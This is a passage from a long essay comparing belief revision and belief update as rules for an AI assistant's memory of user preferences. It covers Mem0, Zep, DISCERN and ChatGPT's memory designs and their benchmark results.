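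If the user says "I've started drinking coffee", the assistant should update instead. Update has no single ranking. Each situation w has its own ranking ≤_w, which orders the other situations by how close they are to w. The assistant takes each situation it considers possible, finds the closest ones in which the new sentence is true, and pools the results:

‖K ⋄ p‖ = ⋃ min(‖p‖, ≤_w), taken over all w in ‖K‖

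Here K ⋄ p is the belief set after updating by p. If closeness is the number of habits that would have to change, the calculation goes like this:

| Where the user may have started | Situations with coffee, and habits changed | Closest |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | Coffee only (0), both (1) | Coffee only |
| Tea only | Both (1), coffee only (2) | Both |

Combining the results in the last column gives "coffee only" and "both", so the user certainly drinks coffee and may or may not drink tea. Revision ruled out "tea only" as a wrong guess about the user, whereas update kept it as a preference the user may have started with.

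Applying Vacuity to a preference memory can lead to unwarranted inferences. The record contained "not both" coffee and tea, and "drinks coffee" did not conflict with anything in it, so Vacuity requires the assistant to keep "not both" and infer that the user does not drink tea. That inference is right if the user was clarifying an existing preference, but unwarranted if the preference has changed.

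Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, compares update and revision postulate by postulate. Update satisfies six of the eight AGM postulates for revision and weaker versions of the other two, Vacuity and Subexpansion. The weaker version of Vacuity requires only that beliefs stay the same when the agent already believes the new sentence. Revision can also restore consistency to a contradictory belief set, which matters for memories as untidy as ChatGPT's older ones. Update cannot, because it starts from the situations the user might have been in, and a contradictory belief set allows none.

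Bonanno concludes that revision and update are closer than most people think, and the example of the vegetarian who took up fish supports this. The assistant considered only one situation possible, "eats neither", and the closest situation with fish is "fish only", so update gives the same answer as revision did. The two agree whenever the assistant is sure where the user started and uses the same ranking for both. They differ when the record links things the assistant is unsure about, as "coffee or tea, but not both" does. A memory made up of plain notes such as "vegetarian" and "likes quiet restaurants" will rarely contain such links, but a memory of habits inferred from a shopping history may contain many.

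### What the wording gives away

The assistant has to know which operation to use, and often its only evidence is the user's wording. "I meant coffee", "I've always drunk coffee" and "you've got that wrong" all correct the record, so they call for revision. "I've started", "I've switched to", "not any more" and "since the baby" report a change. A plain "I drink coffee" is most naturally a clarification, particularly in answer to a question. "Coffee today, please" may be only a temporary exception.

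Some sentences can be read as either a correction or a change. Park's example for Kumiho was "Actually, I prefer cool tones now", where "actually" suggests a correction and "now" suggests a change. An order or a click has no tense to help distinguish them. Bonanno gives an example in which the evidence settles the matter. An agent believes that the lights in two closed rooms are either both on or both off. If a camera shows that the light in room B is on, the agent should conclude that the light in room A is on too. If the agent instead sees a robot enter room B, where movement switches the light on, it should draw no conclusion about room A. "The light in B is on" is true in both cases, so an agent that stored only this sentence could not tell whether to use revision or update.

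"Started" also implies that the user was not drinking coffee before, which the calculation above ignored. An assistant that used this information would first revise its view of the past, leaving "tea only", and then update by c. The closest situation would then be "both", so it would conclude that the user drinks coffee and tea. That conclusion seems hasty, since people who take up coffee often give up tea. If the assistant instead treats swapping drinks as no bigger a change than adding one, "coffee only" and "both" are equally close, and it can't tell whether the user still drinks tea. This uncertainty comes from not knowing how the user changed, whereas in the first calculation it came only from not knowing what the user drank before.

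The result also depends on whether "not both" describes what the user happened to do or is a lasting rule, because the user only ever has one hot drink in the morning. Under a lasting rule, "both" is impossible, so the closest situation to "tea only" in which the user drinks coffee is "coffee only", and update rules out tea just as revision did. Kumiho's logic could not express whether a topic can have only one value, and a builder who adopts update still has to decide this.

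### Where update goes wrong

Update is not a safe default for everything a user says. Friedman and Halpern illustrate this with a car example in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. A woman parks outside her house with a full tank and goes indoors. Later she comes out and finds the car where she left it, and a little after that she notices that the tank is no longer full. She might reasonably suspect that her husband took the car while she was inside. But under the account of update they find most natural, she has to conclude that the fuel disappeared after she came out. Update places anything abnormal as late as possible and doesn't allow her to correct what she believed about the past.

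An assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a user mentions being vegetarian in January, and the assistant finds a folder of chicken recipes in June. If it uses update, it will date the change to June and still interpret the user's choices in March and April as those of a vegetarian. Friedman and Halpern conclude that update is safe only when the agent always gets enough information to determine what changed. They think this is plausible for databases but less so for other uses in AI. They also ask how an agent should decide which operation to use for a given observation, which neither set of postulates specifies.

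Specialists have not settled on Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates as the standard for update either. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi examined ten update operations and found that most of them violate most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable anyway. They also object to reading "or" as "one or the other, but not both", which happens when an update minimizes the number of changes. Suppose a user who drinks neither coffee nor tea says "I've started having coffee or tea in the morning". "Coffee only" and "tea only" each take one change and "both" takes two, so the assistant would conclude that the user never has both, though the user didn't say that.

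### Preferences as comparisons

Many preferences say that one thing is better than another. Such preferences are transitive, so if a user prefers a to b and b to c, the assistant can infer that the user prefers a to c. This means three preferences can conflict even when no two of them do. For example, a over b, b over c and c over a cannot all hold, because they form a cycle. Kumiho's logic treats any two different facts as independent, so all three could stay in memory indefinitely.

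Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, work out how to revise an order of this kind when an authoritative source provides a new comparison that the agent has to accept. The aim is to add the comparison and give up no more of the old order than necessary. For an assistant, the authority is the user, who is a better judge of their own taste than of most facts.

Their *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences (Extended Abstract)* has an example about a streaming service. The service's profile of a user puts an arthouse film (a) above a biopic (b), and the biopic above a comedy (c). Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", the profile says a ≻ b and b ≻ c, from which a ≻ c follows. Then the user tells the service that the comedy is better than the arthouse film. Adding c ≻ a creates a cycle, so the service has to give up at least one of the two comparisons it started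 with:

- If it keeps a ≻ b, the new order is c ≻ a ≻ b.
- If it keeps b ≻ c, the new order is b ≻ c ≻ a.
- If it gives up both, it knows only that c ≻ a and has no view on where the biopic belongs.

The principle "change as little as possible" is not enough to choose between c ≻ a ≻ b and b ≻ c ≻ a. A standard measure of change, the Kendall tau distance, counts the pairs that two orders rank in opposite ways, and both of these orders reverse two pairs of the original. (The complete reversal, c ≻ b ≻ a, reverses three.) The service therefore needs to know which of its old comparisons matters more. If the user's preference for the arthouse film over the biopic is the stronger one, c ≻ a ≻ b is the better choice.

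Haret and Wallner turn this into a general procedure. They distinguish direct comparisons, which are explicit and hold between neighbours in the order, from those that follow by transitivity, much as a belief base distinguishes stored sentences from derived ones. The agent has a ranking of its direct comparisons, from most to least worth keeping. It starts with the new information and adds every old comparison that is not part of any cycle. Then it goes down the ranking and adds each remaining direct comparison unless doing so would complete a cycle. It adds tied comparisons together or not at all.

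Their four postulates have close counterparts in the AGM list:

| Postulate | What it requires | AGM counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The result contains the new information, some of the old direct comparisons and what follows from these, with no cycle. | Closure, Success, Inclusion, Consistency |
| P2 | Comparisons that no cycle involves survive. | Vacuity |
| P3 | Revising by two pieces of information at once yields nothing beyond what comes of revising by the first and then adding the second. | Superexpansion |
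| P4 | If adding the second creates no cycle, revising by both at once yields everything the two steps yield. | Subexpansion |

P1 is stricter than the AGM postulates it replaces. It rules out a result in which the service's memory contains c ≻ a and c ≻ b but no ranking of a and b. Nobody said that the comedy was better than the biopic (c ≻ b), and that preference can't be derived without a ≻ b.

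Haret and Wallner then prove a representation theorem, with one proviso about P3 and P4. A way of revising preferences meets the four postulates exactly when the procedure above can produce it from some ranking of the direct comparisons, with ties allowed. This ranking plays the same role as the plausibility ranking of situations in ordinary revision, and it is also unclear where a builder would get it. Haret and Wallner sketch two simple options. One ranks all comparisons equally, so the service drops both a ≻ b and b ≻ c. The other favours comparisons nearer the top of the order, which gives c ≻ a ≻ b. Neither uses any knowledge of the user. A streaming service could do better by counting how often the user had acted on each comparison, or by asking the user.

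P3 and P4 are reliable only when the two pieces of new information are "coordinated". Roughly, the second piece must not break up any combination of old comparisons that the first would have allowed the agent to keep. One of Haret and Wallner's examples, with four items, shows how P3 can otherwise fail. Applied to films, it adds a documentary (d) ranked below the comedy (c). Suppose the service gives most weight to a ≻ b, then b ≻ c, then c ≻ d. The user says that documentaries are better than arthouse films (d ≻ a). The service keeps a ≻ b and b ≻ c and drops c ≻ d, which gives d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c. If the same message had also said that comedies are better than arthouse films (c ≻ a), b ≻ c would complete a cycle. The service would then skip b ≻ c and have room for the less important c ≻ d, which gives c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b. This breaks P3, because once the first revision has dropped c ≻ d, adding c ≻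 a cannot bring it back. With comparisons, then, even a principled assistant may reach different rankings depending on whether a user's two remarks arrive together.

### New options and new reasons

*Changes in Preference* (Hansson, 1995) had already identified four kinds of change. Revision by "A is better than B" means acquiring that preference, and contraction means no longer holding it. The other two, addition and subtraction, change the set of alternatives, as when a new café opens or an old one closes. They have no obvious equivalent in the AGM model, which assumes a fixed language. Subtraction takes more than deleting a name. If a memory stores only a ≻ b and b ≻ c, and somebody deletes b along with every note that mentions it, the preference for a over c is lost too, although both options are still available and the user's view of them hasn't changed. The memory would have to record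 a ≻ c before deleting b.

Later work brought these operations closer to implementation. *Minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan, 2013) treats a set of preferences as a special kind of logical theory and defines minimal contraction and revision for it. Its algorithm for removing a single preference takes time proportional to the size of the input, so running time is no reason to avoid using minimal contraction for this.

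Haret and Wallner deliberately ignore why a preference changed, but the reason matters in the fact-driven changes that Lang and van der Torre study. Suppose a user prefers the train to flying because they believe it is cheaper. When they learn that train fares have doubled, they start to prefer flying. They still want to save money, and only their belief about which option is cheaper has changed. An assistant could anticipate this switch if it had stored the reason for the preference, but not if it had stored only "prefers the train".

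Storing the reason can lead the assistant to update a preference too early, though. If the assistant hears about the new fares before the user does, it should not record that the user prefers to fly, because the user doesn't prefer that until they learn about the fares. It should mention the fares and let the user decide. Rules for this kind of preference change have to follow the user's beliefs, which may differ from the assistant's. Events can also change preferences that the user never mentions, which raises the separate question of how far a change should spread.

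### Can AGM still govern the record?

Defenders of the postulates reply that a preference memory holds only the assistant's beliefs about its user, so the rules for updating it can stay as they are, whatever rules govern the user's tastes.

The reply works well against the argument from comparisons. The assistant can treat "the user prefers c to a" as an ordinary sentence and transitivity as a background premise, much as a builder could add a one-value rule to Kumiho. In the streaming example, the possible situations are then the six ways of ordering three films. If the service ranks them by their distance from the original order, revising by c ≻ a leaves c ≻ a ≻ b and b ≻ c ≻ a. The service now believes that the user prefers the comedy to the arthouse film and that exactly one of its two other comparisons still holds, without knowing which. Haret and Wallner point out that no single list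 of comparisons can express this state, but a belief set can, because its sentences can contain "or". AGM's answer therefore reflects what the service knows better than either order alone would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats preference change by adding a new kind of sentence to AGM, though it says that some modifications seem necessary. Haret and Wallner place their own operators within the AGM family. Their work is better evidence that comparisons need a richer logic than that they need different principles.

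The argument from change is harder to answer, and the usual attempt is to date each stored sentence. Friedman and Halpern argue that revision doesn't require a static world, only sentences whose truth doesn't change. Adding a date to "the user drinks coffee" produces such a sentence, because the truth of "the user drank coffee in January" doesn't depend on what the user drinks later. If every stored sentence has a date, the assistant can handle a clarification by revising with "the user drank coffee in January" and a report of change by revising with "the user drank coffee in June", so it doesn't need update as a separate operation.

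But dates alone don't tell the assistant what to believe about June. A record that says only "coffee or tea in January, not both" implies nothing about any later month, so the assistant also has to assume that habits tend to last. The result depends on how it does this. The possible situations are now histories, and these are the ones that matter once the user is drinking coffee in June:

| January | June | Habits changed |
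|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | Coffee only | 0 |
| Coffee only | Both | 1 |
| Tea only | Both | 1 |
| Tea only | Coffee only | 2 |

Suppose the assistant ranks histories by the number of changes, and is told only that the user drinks coffee in June. It concludes that the user drank coffee all along and drinks no tea, which is the same answer revision gave without dates. To get update's answer, the assistant has to compare only histories that begin the same way and keep the best one from each starting point. Those are "coffee only" throughout and "tea only" followed by "both", so the assistant leaves open whether the user drinks tea. Friedman and Halpern prove more generally that update comes very close to AGM revision once its sentences carry dates. The main requirement it fails is that the ranking should compare every pair of situations. Some variants of AGM drop that requirement, but the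 theorem behind the eight postulates depends on it.

So a slightly weaker version of AGM can govern a dated record, provided somebody supplies a ranking of histories. That ranking determines whether the assistant concludes that a new coffee drinker still wants tea, and the postulates help no more in choosing it than they did with the vegetarian and the steak.

Preferences can also lapse without anyone reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes AGM and most of its relatives as "input-assimilating", meaning that beliefs change only when new information comes in. Update also needs someone to report the change. Suppose one in ten coffee drinkers gives up coffee each year and none goes back. A note reading "drinks coffee" is then 90% likely to be right after one year and about 59% likely after five, even if the user has said nothing. The formula behind HabitusMem has a term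 for this drift, but neither revision nor update can represent it.

A dated note such as "drank coffee in January 2021" stays true because it is a claim about the past. An assistant can follow every AGM postulate and never have to give it up. But to decide what to order this morning, the assistant needs to know how long such habits usually last, and its builder has to learn that from users.

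## The case for keeping every statement and resolving conflicts at reading time

If a dated note such as "drank coffee in January 2021" never becomes false, an assistant that stores dated statements never has to delete one. Some builders therefore use read-time resolution, in which the memory keeps everything the user says, including contradictions, and resolves a conflict only when somebody consults it. Kumiho instead uses write-time resolution, in which the system decides which preference is current when it stores a new one.

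Supporters of keeping every statement point out that when a statement arrives, the assistant doesn't yet know what it will be asked. It needs the user's present tastes to answer "Where should I book a table?", but it can't answer "What did I use to order there?" if it has deleted the old ones. Mistakes also do more harm at writing time, because a wrongly deleted note is lost for good, while picking the wrong note when answering spoils only that answer.

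### Mem0 stops overwriting

Mem0, a company that makes memory software for AI agents, has built both kinds of memory. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe the first. A language model reads the latest exchange, along with the ten messages before it and a summary of the conversation, and extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar memories already stored, and the model chooses one of four operations:

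- ADD creates a new memory, if no equivalent one exists.
- UPDATE adds complementary detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP changes nothing.

ADD corresponds to expansion and DELETE to contraction, but no postulate governs the choice between them. GPT-4o-mini made that choice case by case. A second version, which stored facts as a graph, marked outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them, so that an agent could still reason about the past.

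In April 2026 Mem0 stopped using UPDATE and DELETE. A single model call now extracts the facts and adds each one as a separate record. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key details and deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. Dropping the comparison between new and old facts also roughly halved extraction time. The company gives the example of a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. An assistant with both cities in memory can interpret "your old neighborhood" as one in New York.

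Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for existing customers, adds that some facts that seemed contradictory were complementary. The extraction step no longer removes anything, but customers can still delete memories or give them expiry dates.

Mem0's scores rose sharply on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Some of these, called "knowledge update" questions, are about facts that changed during the conversations.

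| LongMemEval category | Old version | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge update | 79.5 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Preferences | 76.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| What the assistant said | 46.4 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Temporal reasoning | 51.1 | 93.2 | 97.0 |
| Overall | 67.8 | 93.4 | 94.4 |

Mem0's April announcement now shows the May figures. The knowledge update percentages correspond to 62, 75 and 73 correct answers out of 78, so the score fell by only two questions in May.

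The whole improvement can't be credited to the end of overwriting, because the same release made other changes. It began linking memories that mention the same person or place, and searching by keyword and name as well as by meaning. It also began storing the assistant's own statements, which the old version often ignored. That change probably explains the largest gain in the table, and it has nothing to do with conflicts. Mem0 has not published a test that changes one component at a time. The scores are good evidence that a memory system can stop overwriting and still answer questions about changed facts, but they don't measure how much harm the overwriting did.

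Mem0 did much worse on the contradiction questions in BEAM, a benchmark with far longer histories. It scored 35.7 on histories of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 32.5 on histories of ten million. At a million tokens, contradictions were the lowest-scoring of the ten categories, and "preference following" was the highest, at 88.3. Mem0 gives no BEAM scores for the old version, so we don't know whether overwriting would have done better or worse. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026), updated in September, repeats the overall BEAM scores but gives no newer figure for contradictions.

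Mem0 attributes its weaker results at ten million tokens partly to similar content recurring often in the history, which makes the right memory hard to pick out. An add-only memory accumulates similar content by design. The September article says a complete benchmark should test whether a system can "overwrite stale memories instead of stacking them", but Mem0's own product now stacks them.

### Working out beliefs from a list

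In the usual account of iterated revision, an agent revises its beliefs after every new statement. *Iterated revision as prioritized merging* (Delgrande, Dubois and Lang, 2006) proposes an alternative that matches this kind of memory. The agent keeps the statements in a list, gives each a priority, and combines them into one set of beliefs. Ordinary iterated revision is then the special case in which later statements have higher priority.

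The simplest method is linear merging. The agent accepts the statement with the highest priority, then works down the list, accepting each further statement if it is consistent with those already accepted and skipping it otherwise. If α₁ is the oldest statement and αₙ the newest, the rule is

merge(αₖ, …, αₙ) = αₖ ∧ merge(αₖ₊₁, …, αₙ), if that is consistent

merge(αₖ, …, αₙ) = merge(αₖ₊₁, …, αₙ), otherwise

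and the merge of an empty list contains no beliefs about the user at all. Older statements can therefore fill gaps but can never overturn newer ones. For a list of just two statements, linear merging meets the AGM postulates for revision, so a builder who keeps everything has not had to reject AGM.

Suppose a user makes three statements about their diet. In January they say "I eat neither meat nor fish" (¬m ∧ ¬f), in April "I've started eating fish" (f), and in September "I've gone off fish again" (¬f). The assistant's beliefs depend on when somebody asks:

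| Asked in | Newest statement | Next | Oldest | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | ¬m ∧ ¬f: accept | | | Eats neither |
| May | f: accept | ¬m ∧ ¬f: skip | | Eats fish, no view on meat |
| October | ¬f: accept | f: skip | ¬m ∧ ¬f: accept | Eats neither |

In May the assistant loses "eats no meat", because linear merging accepts or skips whole statements. Deleting the January note in April would have had the same effect. In October, however, the January statement applies again because it is consistent with the September one, so the assistant recovers "eats no meat". If the note had been deleted, the assistant would have only the information about fish, and might suggest a steak.

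But the same mechanism can also bring back an outdated statement. Suppose Mem0's user, who said "I live in New York" and later "I live in San Francisco", now says "I don't live in San Francisco any more". Assume a background rule that a person lives in one city at a time. Linear merging accepts the newest statement, skips the one about San Francisco, and then accepts "I live in New York" because it conflicts with nothing accepted so far. It concludes that the user has moved back to New York, which the user never said. A memory that had deleted New York when the user moved would correctly have no current city recorded.

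Whether an old statement should revive thus depends on what it is about, which linear merging does not take into account. It is reasonable to guess that someone who gives up fish has returned to their earlier diet, but much less reasonable to guess that someone who leaves a city has moved back to their previous one.

Delgrande and colleagues see no general reason to favour recent statements when the world isn't changing. If three friends leave messages about a party you missed, you can't tell from the order of the messages which is right, so they would rank them by reliability. They accept that recency makes sense when the world does change, as a user's tastes do. But an assistant also learns things in less reliable ways than being told. If a user says they are vegetarian and a week later orders chicken, perhaps for a guest, ranking by recency would put the chicken order above the statement,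 while ranking by reliability would do the reverse. A builder who has kept both can try one ranking and later switch to the other. This seems to me a stronger argument for keeping everything than any of the benchmark scores, because it holds even if the first ranking is wrong.

### Closing a fact without erasing it

Zep, a memory service built on software called Graphiti, takes a middle approach. It keeps the raw messages and extracts facts from them into a graph. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes a similar system, Zep attaches four timestamps to each fact. Two mark when the fact started and stopped being true, and two mark when the system recorded it and when the system stopped treating it as current. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep gives the old one an end date and keeps it in the graph.

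To illustrate, suppose the assistant stored "eats no fish" on 5 January, and on 10 June the user says "I've been eating fish since March". A record with four times could look like this:

| Fact | Held from | Held until | Recorded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats no fish | January | March | 5 January | 10 June |
| Eats fish | March | | 10 June | |

The assistant can now tell what the user ate in April (fish) and what it had on record in April (no fish). Friedman and Halpern objected that update places a change as late as possible, which here would be June. The table avoids that mistake. If the user had instead said "you misunderstood, I never minded fish", the software could close the old record on 10 June and mark it as never true. The four times are therefore enough to record whether a change was a revision or an update, but the software still has to work out which it was from the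 user's words.

Closing also fixes the problem with New York. The user's move to San Francisco closes "lives in New York", so when they leave San Francisco the assistant has no current address for them. But the diet example now goes wrong if the January note is stored as a single fact, "eats neither meat nor fish". The April statement closes all of it, and nothing reopens it in September. Storing meat and fish as separate facts would avoid this, as it did for Kumiho's travel profile.

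Zep decides what contradicts what at writing time, so Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026) count it in *DISCERN* among the systems that resolve conflicts in the store. As with Mem0, a wrong decision does not destroy the evidence. But accurate dates help only if the search uses them, and *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. A closed fact could then come back ahead of the current one, as blue came back ahead of black in Kumiho.

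Mem0 has since moved towards the same design. According to Mem0's *The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm Now Has Temporal Reasoning* (2026), which announced the May version, facts about the same changing situation now share a key. When a new state replaces an old one, the software gives the old one an end date. It also recognises questions about the present, such as "Where does Alice work now?", and ranks the current job higher. Mem0 therefore resumed part of its reconciliation at writing time a month after stopping it, but without deleting anything.

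The same release offered an optional feature called memory decay, which multiplies a memory's search score by up to 1.5 if the assistant has used it recently and by as little as 0.3 if it has gone unused for a long time. But recent use is a poor guide to whether a memory is true. A memory of a nut allergy that scores 0.8 for relevance could fall to 0.24 after a long period without use, which would rank it below a barely relevant note that recent use had raised from 0.2 to 0.3. An outdated preference that the assistant keeps consulting would meanwhile stay near the top.

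### What models do with both facts

If both facts are stored, whatever reads them, usually a language model, has to resolve the conflict. An earlier benchmark, STALE, found that agents often act on outdated memories. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) asked which features of a stored note lead them to do so. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 small tasks such as booking a user's usual airline. Each task had three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

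In half of the tasks, the memory was the only source of the answer. In the other half, the prompt also contained an authoritative entry, such as a calendar, with the correct value. When the memory was the only source and held just the outdated value, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. This doesn't show poor judgement, because they had no other information. The condition in which the memory held both values is a better test of read-time resolution. The table shows how often each model acted on the outdated value.

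| What the model saw | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and correct values, both in memory | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Correct value in the calendar, plain old note in memory | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct value in the calendar, old note made to look newer | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The two larger models were almost perfect on a plain conflict, which supports resolving conflicts at reading time. With a misleading date, they did worse than the smaller ones. Hu and Ramachandran then varied the note's date, label, source and position separately. Putting a newer date on the old note made the 4B and 8B models 52 and 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, compared with 26 and 15 points for the two smaller models. A difference of one day was enough, and the larger models read the dates correctly and relied on them.

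They applied the rule "newest first" to a note with the wrong date. A memory system in use could easily produce such notes. Mem0 now gives the assistant's statements the same weight as the user's. Suppose a user is vegetarian in January and starts eating fish in March, but the assistant misses the change and says in June, "Since you're vegetarian, try the lentils". The memory might then record the January diet with a June date.

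Another experiment tested the same conflict in three forms. When both items were unmarked, the models chose correctly 37% to 49% of the time. Adding each item's source and date raised this to 79% and 72% for the two small models and to 90% and 95% for the two large ones. When the researchers removed the outdated item beforehand, accuracy was 95% for the smallest model and 100% for the rest. An instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect on accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Kumiho relied on a similar instruction to stop the assistant from using the wrong favourite colour.

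These models are small, and today's leading ones may do better. The tasks also came from templates, and the models read a fixed text instead of searching a live memory. Still, the misleading date had a similar effect on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

Software can keep every statement in storage, resolve conflicts when a question comes in, and show the model only the statement it selects. The experiment with the removed item therefore doesn't fully make the case for deleting old statements when new ones arrive.

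### Letting code pick the winner

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, built a reader of this kind. They used questions from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that gives the system a long list of numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and tells it that higher numbers are newer. Their reader works in three steps:

1. A keyword search fetches ten passages.
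2. A language model lists every fact in them that matches the question, without choosing between them.
3. A line of code returns the fact with the highest number.

With GPT-4o-mini, this reader answered 78.0% of the simpler questions correctly, averaged over four list lengths. The same model scored 67.2% when it answered directly from the same passages. On the longest list, the scores were 82% and 61%.

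Most of the improvement came from making the model write out the candidates before anything chose between them, rather than from the line of code. When Reddy and Challaram let the language model choose from its own list in the third step, it scored 76.0% on average and the same 82% on the longest list. The direct version also ran with a different prompt and more randomness, so the listing may not account for all of the improvement. The advantage of code is that it makes the same choice every time, and a builder can inspect the rule or replace it.

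About half of the wrong answers that Reddy and Challaram spot-checked came from matching the question to the wrong subject or relation. So the main difficulty is telling whether two statements are about the same thing, which was also the problem in Kumiho when filing preferences under titles. Resolving conflicts at reading time postpones that judgement but doesn't make it easier.

The approach also lost its advantage on more natural material. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, the three-step reader got 26 right and direct answering got 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The reader failed one question about the state before the current one because it always returned the newest fact, even though the old one was still in storage. It failed some yes-or-no questions because it returned the supporting fact without saying "yes" or "no".

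The benchmark has a flaw that affects any such rule. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program that applied "the newest statement wins" to MemoryAgentBench, with no learning. It answered 80.25% of the questions correctly. On 67 of those it missed, the official answer depends on a statement that a later one had replaced. For instance, the list first says that the capital of India is New Delhi and later that it is Grosseto, yet the official answer is New Delhi. A system that followed the instructions would lose marks on these 67 questions, which make up a third of the multi-step questions on the longest list.

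Even a perfect score would only show that a system can follow the stated order. *MemTxn* (2026), which uses a similar rule to choose the latest version of a fact, says that the rule applies chronology and does not establish truth. A survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), warns against using one newest-wins rule for every conflict, because two statements can both be valid in different contexts, as with the user who likes cool tones in general and warm ones in the bedroom.

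### Answering, asking or declining

A reader can do more than choose the newest fact. DISCERN, the system that Ahuja and colleagues built at Amazon for sales assistants, keeps every observation in a permanent log and builds a graph from it. When a question comes in, a language model searches the graph, and the system takes one of four actions:

| What the search finds | Action |
|---|---|
| Two or more people or companies the question could mean | Ask which one |
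| No match, or a match with no current value for what was asked | Decline to answer |
| One match, whose value has never changed | Give the value |
| One match, whose value has changed | Give the latest value and mention the earlier one |

The last action would suit many preferences. If the assistant says, "You used to avoid fish, but you told me in April that you'd started eating it," the user can correct a mistake before the assistant passes it on to the restaurant.

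Ahuja and colleagues tested DISCERN on 310 questions about invented companies, 100 of which had no answer in the memory. DISCERN correctly declined to answer 91 of those and wrongly declined fewer than 3% of the rest, the best balance of the nine systems compared. It also had the highest average score on the 210 answerable questions, 0.861 against 0.806 for the runner-up. But that average gives equal weight to four categories of very different sizes. DISCERN's lead comes from the smallest, 15 questions where the system should ask which company the user meant. DISCERN got 12 of these right and the runner-up 6. On the 40 questions about the latest value of a changed fact, DISCERN scored 90% and the runner-up 97.5%. If every question counts equally, the runner-up leads by about 189 to 184. Ahuja and colleagues weighted the categories equally so that easy ones would not mask results on hard ones,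 which is reasonable, but the result is better evidence that DISCERN knows when to ask or decline than that it handles changed facts well.

DISCERN also resolves some conflicts before reading time. When a new value arrives, it marks the old one as superseded, because its decision rule assumes that each attribute has at most one current value. That works for a company's revenue, but it could wrongly mark some cuisines a user still likes as superseded, as a one-value rule could in Kumiho. Unlike with a memory that deletes old statements, someone who noticed the mistake could rebuild the graph from the log.

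A log of the user's statements doesn't contain preferences the user never stated. Mem0 gives the example of a user who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months. A memory that only stores and retrieves would have eight records of pad thai but no record that the user loves Thai food, so retrieval alone wouldn't be enough to choose where to book dinner. The assistant could infer this preference each time someone asks about dinner, or a model could infer it once and store it, in which case the memory would contain a sentence the user never said.

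## The case for letting a language model rewrite the user's profile

Supporters of the fourth position want a language model to infer preferences, such as that love of Thai food, from everything a user has said and done. From time to time, the model rereads the history and writes a new profile. It has no separate operations like Mem0's ADD and DELETE, and no fixed rule for choosing between conflicting statements. Supporters argue that if the model understands what the user meant, it can also work out what to keep.

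### From a list of notes to a profile

ChatGPT came to this design in three steps. The saved memories of 2024 relied on a tool called "bio". According to the instructions quoted in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024), the model saved information by addressing a message to the tool, and the text then appeared in its context in later conversations. The instructions didn't ask the model to compare a new note with the old ones.

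That was adequate for the preferences that OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* gave as examples, such as a programmer's usual language or the format of a monthly business review, which people rarely change. It worked badly for anything temporary. In one of OpenAI's later examples, a user says "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight". Later, back home in California, the user asks for take-out that is still open. ChatGPT replies that it's 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and lists places there that are open all night.

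ChatGPT can also remember a request more broadly than the user intended. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that it has remembered a dislike of lentils ever since a reporter asked it for a vegetarian meal plan without them. The reporter may well dislike lentils, but someone who had eaten them three days in a row could have made the same request.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls "dreaming". ChatGPT kept using saved memories alongside the first version, so the old notes could still be misleading. OpenAI now says that version partly made up for outdated notes but was never good enough to work alone.

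The version of ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 is meant to do so. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, which ChatGPT updates in the background. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Some users can still switch back to the old list.

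### A planned trip becomes a past one

Dreaming can change a memory when the user has said nothing new, which neither revision nor update can do. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But a store of dated facts could handle many of these cases, because "Trip to Singapore, July 2026" stays accurate and ordinary software can compare its date with today's.

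The rewritten sentence also claims more than the evidence supports. The user said they were going, but may have cancelled since. Even combined with today's date, the old note doesn't imply that the trip took place, so the new sentence violates Inclusion. "You were planning to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be safe. Most planned trips happen, and an assistant that never assumed so would be tiresome. But once the model has written "You went", a later rewrite may treat that guess as something the user said.

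### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI set three objectives for ChatGPT's memory and tested each design against them. The first is to carry useful context forward. For example, a user who asks what to buy for "my photography setup" should get an answer that fits the camera they already described. The second is to follow preferences and constraints, so that a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The third is to stay current, which OpenAI tests with prompts whose right answer depends on how much time has passed.

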